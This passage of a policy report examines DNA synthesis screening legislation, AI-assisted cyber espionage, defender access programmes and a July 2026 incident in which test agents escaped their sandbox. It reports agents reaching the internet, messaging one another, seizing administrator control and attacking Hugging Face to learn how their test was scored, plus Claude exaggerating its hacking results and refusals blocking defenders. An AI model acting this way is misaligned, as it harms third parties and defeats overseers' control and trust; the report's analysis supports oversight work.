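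The bill also doesn't explicitly require a company that finds a dangerous order to refuse it, report the customer to the FBI or keep records. Commerce could add these duties in its rules, and auditors could hardly do their work without records. But the November policy already requires records and reports, so Congress would do better to put both requirements in the law than to leave them to Commerce's discretion.

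### Support and delay in Congress

In an open letter published on 3 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Three weeks later, in a letter to the director of OSTP, Democratic senator Ossoff (2026) quoted its warning that the "knowledge barriers" that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons may erode.

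The letter was easy for AI companies to sign because, as ChinaTalk points out, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA companies. Signatures from DNA companies are therefore more persuasive. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by FAI, one of the letter's organisers, says that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. The manufacturers have a commercial motive, since companies that already screen lose business to cheaper rivals that don't, but here their interest largely coincides with the public's.

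Even so, Congress has moved slowly. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), House members introduced a bipartisan bill on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. This is probably the bill by Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan that ChinaTalk calls narrower than the Senate's. Both bills were still pending in mid-November, and neither appears to have moved since. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed expires. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

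The House passed another bill, H.R. 3029, in July, but it would only support voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Good standards would help Commerce write rules later, but a careless company could ignore the standards.

### How much screening is enough

ChinaTalk argues that a single loosely regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone, but IFP thinks the world could greatly reduce the risk without reaching every company. IFP aims for more than 80% of companies to screen orders by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

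If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, a company picked at random has a 72% chance of catching a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). But a buyer who knows of one company that doesn't screen can order there and avoid being caught. The 80% target therefore only helps if buyers can't tell which companies don't screen.

IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thieves couldn't tell which, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack. The comparison is useful but too optimistic, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas an attacker may need only a few successful orders.

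In IFP's own model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, which is less than the comparison suggests, and protection improves rapidly once more than 50–60% of companies screen. Repeated attempts explain some of this pattern, which simple multiplication misses because it assumes each additional company adds the same benefit. In the table below, the buyer picks a company at random for each attempt. When screening catches him, the police arrest him half the time, which is an invented rate. Otherwise he tries again until he succeeds or is arrested.

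| Companies that screen | Chance of catching one order | Chance that the buyer eventually gets the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 44% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 20% to 50% lowers the buyer's chance of success by 19 percentage points, and raising coverage from 50% to 80% lowers his chance by 27 points. If companies refused orders but never reported anyone, he would eventually succeed in every row. Reporting is therefore about as important as coverage, so its absence from S. 3741 is more serious.

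Rules for federally funded buyers also make it difficult to hide which suppliers screen orders. Grantees have to know which suppliers are certified, so an attacker can probably find out too and look for one that isn't. Some uncertified companies may screen anyway, but the attacker would have fewer companies to try. A national mandate avoids most of this problem, because an attacker would have to assume that any company operating in the country might screen.

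### Europe and Britain

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than current American policy by making screening a legal requirement. IFP describes the act as a largely deregulatory package with screening among its core security provisions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve it. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary, as the American guidance of 2010 was. According to IFP, a 2025 government strategy made mandatory screening a priority.

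These differences matter to companies that sell across borders. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins also thinks conditions on access to the US market may spread screening abroad without a treaty. One company is weak evidence, but grant rules could plausibly have this effect wherever American grants pay for a large share of orders.

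It will work less well on companies with few American customers. The European Union has only 11% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, while China has a third. Even if every company outside China screened orders, coverage would reach only 67%. Several leading Chinese companies already screen voluntarily, so coverage could reach 80%, but only if more of them join. ChinaTalk therefore recommends that the United States bring up screening in its AI talks with China.

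The forum post *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* suggests putting foreign companies that don't screen orders on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. This may have less effect than intended, because the list mainly restricts what Americans can sell to a company, not what they can buy from it. A ban on importing unscreened DNA would be more direct, though it wouldn't stop an attacker outside the United States.

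### What screening would cost

Small companies have the strongest complaint about cost. By IFP's figures, checking a customer by hand would cost 7% to 20% of the price of a typical gene order if the customer ordered only once, or less than 2% with AI assistance. Companies would still have to pay staff to handle difficult cases and audits, and a small firm has fewer orders to spread that cost over. S. 3741 would help a little by offering technical assistance with ambiguous results and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

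The cost to society as a whole looks modest. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. But the benefit consists of avoided pandemics, so the estimate depends heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

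### Benchtop machines and short pieces

The November policy requires new benchtop machines, which let laboratories print their own DNA, to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. S. 3741 covers the makers and resellers of these machines but doesn't clearly require the machine itself to check each sequence, so Commerce could require only a check on the buyer.

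Older machines are a harder problem. 王 reports Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warning that the November policy applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. IFP says that few machines are in use so far and that building screening into new ones is far easier than adding it later, which is a good reason to act soon. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA screening projects.

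Buyers can also avoid the 50-letter threshold by ordering many shorter pieces from different suppliers and joining them, as Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out. Monrad and colleagues say that because of new assembly techniques, screening whole genes is no longer enough on its own. S. 3741 sets no minimum length, and its central system for split orders is the better answer. But short pieces are harder to recognise, and up to five times as many companies make them.

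### The list and AI-designed sequences

Commerce would have to decide who may see its list of dangerous sequences. The bill requires strong confidentiality for the system that updates the list, but doesn't specify whether the list itself would be public. Publishing the entries for well-known pathogens would reveal little, because their genomes are already available. A new entry is more sensitive, since it could alert attackers to a newly discovered danger. Commerce could publish the entries for well-known pathogens and keep recent additions secret, though researchers would then find it harder to challenge a mistaken flag.

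The list also limits what the bill can do about AI. Companies would have to screen for "all sequences of concern included in the list", and a newly designed toxin wouldn't be on it. The bill directs NIST to develop guidelines for judging new sequences and to build prototype models that predict what a sequence does. But until Commerce turned that research into rules, a company that missed an unlisted design would probably not have broken the law.

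NTI wants NIST to also test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which would at least show Commerce how much the list misses. IFP considers this less urgent than getting more companies to screen, which is the right order for now. But Commerce would only have to review its rules every two years, while Twist's head of biosecurity has suggested testing every six months.

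## Cyberattacks: banning attackers and giving defenders early access

A DNA company can refuse to make a dangerous gene, but hackers don't have to order anything from a supplier. They need a flaw in someone's software, and only the people who make or run that software can fix the flaw. An AI developer can still help by closing the accounts of attackers who use its model and by letting defenders use a new model before attackers have anything as good, and Anthropic has tried both.

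### A spying campaign in Anthropic's logs

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

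Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do and how quickly the requests came. At the busiest times, several arrived every second, too fast for a person to be directing each one. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Single requests revealed much less, because each looked like a routine technical job and the group claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic eventually noticed the attack because it went on for so long.

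The investigation took ten days, which is quick for one of this size. Anthropic warned some of the affected organisations, contacted the authorities and banned accounts as it found them, which didn't require a court order or an agency's approval. But Claude needed only a few hours for each stage of an attack, so the group could do a lot of damage before Anthropic had found every account. Anthropic told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

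Outside security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that other organisations can look for in their own logs. The report also gives no evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned whether attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else does.

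The missing indicators are the more serious problem, because without them a company that Anthropic hadn't warned couldn't use the report to check whether it was a victim. Tentler's doubt has some support in the report. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results. Claude's share of the work is also Anthropic's own estimate. But the confirmed break-ins are serious whatever that share was.

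Closing the accounts stopped the group from using Claude under those names, but the group could still carry out attacks. Its other tools were mostly ordinary open-source security programs, so it could probably have continued with another company's model, where Anthropic couldn't see what it was doing. If it had switched to a model running on its own computers, no developer would have had logs of its activity.

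A developer also can't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. Only the victims could shut them out, so Anthropic's warnings probably mattered at least as much as its bans. Anthropic now does this work routinely. Its misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 labelled groups, though some may not have been hackers.

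### Why early access helps more than it would in biology

In cybersecurity, finding a flaw is a large part of fixing it, because a report that helps an attacker exploit a program also helps its maker repair it. By contrast, a model that can design a toxin doesn't necessarily provide an antidote. A patch also costs much less to copy than a vaccine. Defenders who get a capable model first can therefore repair flaws before attackers find them, as they do in the IAPS proposal's hypothetical cyber scenario.

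The lead time is only useful if people install the patch. A patch can increase the danger for those who don't, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Software researchers usually try to limit this problem by waiting about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing details of the flaw.

This was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

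Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because the company had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. Such safeguards are hard to design because a security tester and a criminal may make the same request. In May, Anthropic said that no AI developer had solved this problem.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The update also says that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser,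 fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Anthropic's previous model.

These results make it likely that Mythos was a real advance. Schneier still has a point, because Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If so, keeping Mythos private prevented only some of the danger, and repairing software quickly was even more urgent.

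### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

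At first, Glasswing partners also had to keep their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic dropped this condition in May. The change was sensible because many companies use the same software, so one company's discovery can warn the others.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

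Since October, defenders have been able to apply for one of three tiers of trusted access to Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
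| Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | No target |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. For the two upper tiers, an organisation must also background-check its staff, and anyone testing a system needs permission from someone with authority over it. The US government helps review every application for the top tier, and Anthropic is moving the Glasswing partners to that tier. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

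These checks make it harder to falsely claim to work for a security firm, as GTG-1002 did. But a real firm can still employ a dishonest tester or have its account stolen, so Anthropic generally stores participants' conversations and requires extra login security.

### Many more flaws found than repaired

Besides giving Mythos to its partners, Anthropic used it and other Claude models to search open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a public dashboard, which gave these totals on 2 November:

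| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so most of the reports aren't the false alarms that AI tools have often sent to maintainers. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, partly because some maintainers asked for unchecked findings. At least 28,000 possible flaws had reached neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer.

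Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched. The unpatched flaws may be harder to fix or belong to projects where nobody has time to fix them.

Companies that repair their own software have done much better. Anthropic reports that businesses using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These businesses have paid staff and can change their code without first persuading an outside maintainer to read a report. The shortage is therefore mainly in people who can check and repair open-source software.

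The dashboard also partly addresses complaints about secrecy. Schneier objected that Anthropic asked people to trust its claims without seeing the details. In June the security company VulnCheck found it odd that the dashboard had listed just 27 repaired flaws for almost three weeks. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. For findings that are still secret, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the description. When it later releases the description, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic didn't make up the finding later and backdate it, but it doesn't show that a secret finding is serious or even real.

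### One flaw from discovery to repair

One of the flaws Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an open-source program that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections and verify what they are connecting to. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that the device would accept as genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but wolfSSL is usually built into other products, so several more people have to act before a device is safe.

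| Step | Who controls it | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Anthropic | Little, now that a model can search |
| Confirm and report it | Anthropic and outside security firms | Too few expert reviewers |
| Write the patch | wolfSSL's maintainers | Other urgent reports |
| Add the patch to a product | The company that makes the device | The company may no longer support old models |
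| Install the update | The device's owner or operator | Equipment may have to be tested or switched off first |
| Chase those who haven't installed it | CISA for federal civilian agencies; other regulators in some industries | Most private operators can ignore the advice |

Anthropic controls the first step and part of the second. The dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainer releases a patch, with a warning that users may not have installed it. Nobody appears to have published how many devices still run the old version of wolfSSL. Without such figures for the most important flaws, outsiders can't tell how much safer Glasswing has made the world.

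A software flaw can be fixed faster when one company controls more of the steps between finding it and installing the patch. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser that OpenAI found with one of its models and reported to Google. Google wrote the patch and could deliver it directly, because Chrome normally updates itself. A water company with twenty-year-old pumps can't let its systems update themselves, because a faulty update might interrupt the supply.

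A government agency can also find software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from MikroTik, which makes network equipment. The team tested the flaws on real devices and reported them to the company. After MikroTik released patches, the team confirmed that the patches stopped attacks it had already observed. The equipment's owners still had to install them.

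### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the separate filters that screen other users' cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research. Unlike Anthropic's upper tiers, both are open to individuals as well as organisations.

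In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. The same model completed 2% with Blue access, still refusing most of the requests without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95%. Blue is useful for investigating an attack or reviewing code, but someone who needs to prove that a difficult flaw is dangerous will usually need Red.

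On 1 September OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company would make Astra widely available but initially give its advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, and later to users of Daybreak Blue.

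Anthropic at first withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI restricted only some of Astra's capabilities. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model for ordinary work, but relies more on safeguards. In tests of prompts designed to get past its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters and account monitoring to catch some of the other 8.5%.

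The safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were refusing many requests from defenders. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face's security staff couldn't use the leading models to respond. Alex Goller, a solution architect at the security firm Illumio, says in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It will help only organisations that have applied before an attack, since even a two-day check is too slow once someone is in the network.

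In November OpenAI introduced a successor to its specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the new model to find flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. These limits matter in authorised testing because a model that goes on to attack a neighbouring system may harm someone who never agreed to the test.

### What CISA can order

CISA, which would lead on cyberattacks under the IAPS proposal, can order federal civilian agencies to repair their systems. A 2021 directive gives them deadlines to fix every flaw in CISA's public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw enters this catalogue only when there is evidence that attackers have used it, so most of Mythos's discoveries wouldn't qualify. CISA can issue an emergency directive for a serious flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Neither kind of order applies to military or intelligence systems.

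CISA can publish warnings, scan an organisation's systems if the organisation agrees, and help after an attack. It can also require an internet provider to identify the owner of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure, so that CISA can warn them. It can't order a software company to write a patch or a hospital to install one. Some other agencies have stronger powers over particular industries. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, can impose cybersecurity rules on pipeline operators.

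A large company with its own security team often needs only advice, such as which of a thousand patches to install first. Advice is much less useful to a small water company where the same person runs the pumps and the computers. That company needs someone to come and help, but CISA has fewer people to send, since its staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later. In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments protect their networks.

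Ordering operators to install patches faster would also be risky, because they use the time to test updates, and a faulty update can stop a hospital's equipment as effectively as an attack. But regulators could reasonably require operators of essential services to install patches for the most dangerous flaws by a deadline, or to explain how they have protected the equipment in the meantime. Small operators would need to be given money or staff to comply.

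### The law that protects companies that share warnings

Anthropic's warnings about GTG-1002 could have raised legal problems. A company that shares details of an attack may reveal a customer's information, and rivals that exchange information may break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA) reduces both risks. It protects companies from liability for sharing technical information about threats if they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal details. It also exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange such information for security purposes.

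The protection covers information about attackers' methods, defensive measures and software flaws. Anthropic could therefore tell OpenAI how to recognise GTG-1002, or tell a competitor of wolfSSL about a similar flaw. It is less clear whether the law covers test results showing that an unreleased model can find such flaws, because they describe a product's ability rather than a particular threat. The IAPS proposal included new legal assurance for sharing this kind of information.

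The law has also become unreliable. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, shortly after Anthropic's ten-day investigation, and Congress revived it in November. An extension in early 2026 ran only until 30 September, so protection for anything shared since then depends on a further renewal. Companies can still share information without the law, but their lawyers have more reason to check each warning first. During an attack that lasts hours, that delay could make the warning useless. A permanent law would be better, and Congress could extend it to cover test results about dangerous capabilities at the same time.

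### Should AI companies choose whom to protect?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which defenders get their best models, although they answer to shareholders, not the public. A hospital that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the second decision. The US government helps review the top tier, which provides some oversight but does little to reassure foreign applicants. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to the work.

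In April, someone had to decide quickly who would get early access, and only the company that had trained the model could do so. Large software makers were a good choice because when Microsoft repairs Windows, it also protects people outside Glasswing. This argument is weaker for banks and power companies, which have their own systems. If Mythos finds a flaw in one bank's private software, fixing it doesn't protect other banks. The case for published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals grows stronger as the programme expands.

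Smaller organisations have also had to wait. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools, but by June Glasswing had only about 200 members. The new tiers help, since even an individual can apply for the lowest. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes another route, where security firms build the models into services their customers already use. This route is probably more useful to small operators, which may have no one who could act on a list of flaws.

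Other countries have the same complaint, because American companies control both programmes. The companies have partly addressed it. OpenAI says it has given access to NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses its tools to protect civilian systems. All of these are American allies or partners. Other countries will benefit from patches to shared software, but may have to wait longer for help with their own software.

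The hardest criticism to answer is that the programmes create more work for volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In November, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explained that three of the dashboard's totals had fallen because many reported findings duplicated one another. Some maintainers had therefore probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

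Money would help open-source maintainers, but much of what the companies offer is free use of AI. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million Anthropic fund for repairing open-source software, made up of credits for using Claude. Credits can help a maintainer write a patch but don't pay for the time spent checking it. Anthropic's original $4 million in cash would come to less than $6,000 for each of the 680 projects that have received its reports.

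Maintainers seem to fix more flaws when a report comes with a tested patch. OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits to supply such patches, and says it identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. That is about 24% of the issues, twice the share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired under Anthropic's programme. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI works with far fewer projects and may have chosen ones that wanted help. But the difference is plausible, since a volunteer can probably check a good patch faster than write one.

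The last objection is that early access gives defenders very little time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had one sooner. In May, Mythos Preview had the best results on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. By September, OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, but the model also did well on newer flaws.

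The lead time ends when a company releases an equally capable model without good safeguards, or publishes the model's weights. It doesn't end if a rival builds such a model but restricts it, as OpenAI did. At their present pace, maintainers won't have finished repairing the reported flaws by the time it ends. They had repaired 629 by 2 November, about 30 weeks after Glasswing began. If they repair as many in the next 30 weeks, about 3,800 of the flaws already reported will still be open at the end of May 2027. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial, and better tools may speed up the work, but Anthropic will also have found more flaws by then.

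## Loss of control: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. An agent is an AI model equipped to carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents offline, but they found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic could close the accounts of spies it caught using Claude, but OpenAI had no customer to ban because it was running the agents itself.

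OpenAI's technical report called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It is therefore the best evidence so far on the IAPS proposal's suggestion that the developer may be the most relevant defender against loss of control. OpenAI had the necessary access, since it controlled the servers, the models' weights and the records of the agents' actions. But Hugging Face stopped the attack, and almost six more days passed before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

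### Nine days from the attack to its source

The agents first got secret data out of Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, puts the last of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the company's security team had cut off network access.

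| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | What let them do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut off the intruders | Control of its own network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack, which it had also reported to the police | Its own logs |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Investigated an alert and began stopping the test | Control of its research servers |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Compared evidence and found that it matched | Each company's records |
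| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible | Its findings from the day before |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | Shut down the family of models behind most of the attack | Control of the weights and servers |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a pause in some of its training | Control of its own research |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research | Published separate reports | OpenAI's records, which it let the outside researchers use |

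On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had got any of OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that the intruder was its own AI. The alert on 19 July came from a different break-in, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and digital keys that open accounts) among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies connected the two incidents on the day they compared this evidence. If the agents had done nothing noticeable after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

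OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of a group of research servers.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for about six weeks before the attack. The agents had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

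| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | The team that saw this did not get the news to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Traced the scan to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and made themselves its administrators | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July |

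The decision on 27 June is understandable, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because staff knew by then that agents had taken over a service outside their assigned task. Staff treated this mainly as a security hole to close, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet through another one.

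The IAPS proposal dealt with how a company would get a warning to the right government office, but in this case the warning didn't even reach the right people inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have triggered a response sooner.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents in time. These monitors check the reasoning its models write out as they work for signs of cheating or sabotage. They covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

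That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking an unrelated company was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. But OpenAI made the claim after using its knowledge of this attack to improve its monitors. An attack that looked different, or agents that wrote less about their plans, would be a harder test of those monitors.

### What Hugging Face could see

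According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company closed the holes that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to change theirs. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

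To work out what the intruders had accessed, Hugging Face's staff gave the log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents, which reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The leading commercial models wouldn't process the attackers' commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers, where no developer's filters could block the analysis.

None of this revealed who was behind the attack. The agents were running inside OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. Hugging Face had instead considered that the attack might come from a commercial model whose user had got past its safeguards, or from an open-weight model without any.

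Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it couldn't switch off the agents or warn their other targets. The agents also used accounts on other services and launched attacks from a customer's program they had taken over on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal could have shut down the server if it had known. OpenAI had to find these victims in its own records and tell them.

On 28 July OpenAI listed four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a few more from other tests. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. That figure comes from a broad review of OpenAI's models, not just the July attack. The increase still suggests that a developer needs months to learn what its agents have done, even when it has the records.

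### Shutting down every copy

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it acted on a scale that no outside defender could have matched. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders that the agents had used to exchange messages. The staff also blocked the hacking test from running and cut off the research machines' outgoing internet traffic. They didn't need a court order or another company's help for this.

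By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the attack and had locked away the weights. On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. They then found another saved version of the model family still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July.

Nine days after learning that its agents were responsible, OpenAI was still finding copies on its machines. There is no sign that the copy it found then did any harm, but OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list of what was running. It is now building tools that can stop every test of a given kind at once.

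Even when the agents worked through other companies' machines, their models ran on OpenAI's servers, so stopping the models also stopped the agents. OpenAI couldn't have done this if someone had stolen the weights, or if the agents had copied the weights and started running them elsewhere. In either case, it could only have described the model to others and helped them look for it.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

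OpenAI published little at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (24 July 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date for it, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. On 29 July the company agreed to let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

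Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using with more safeguards.

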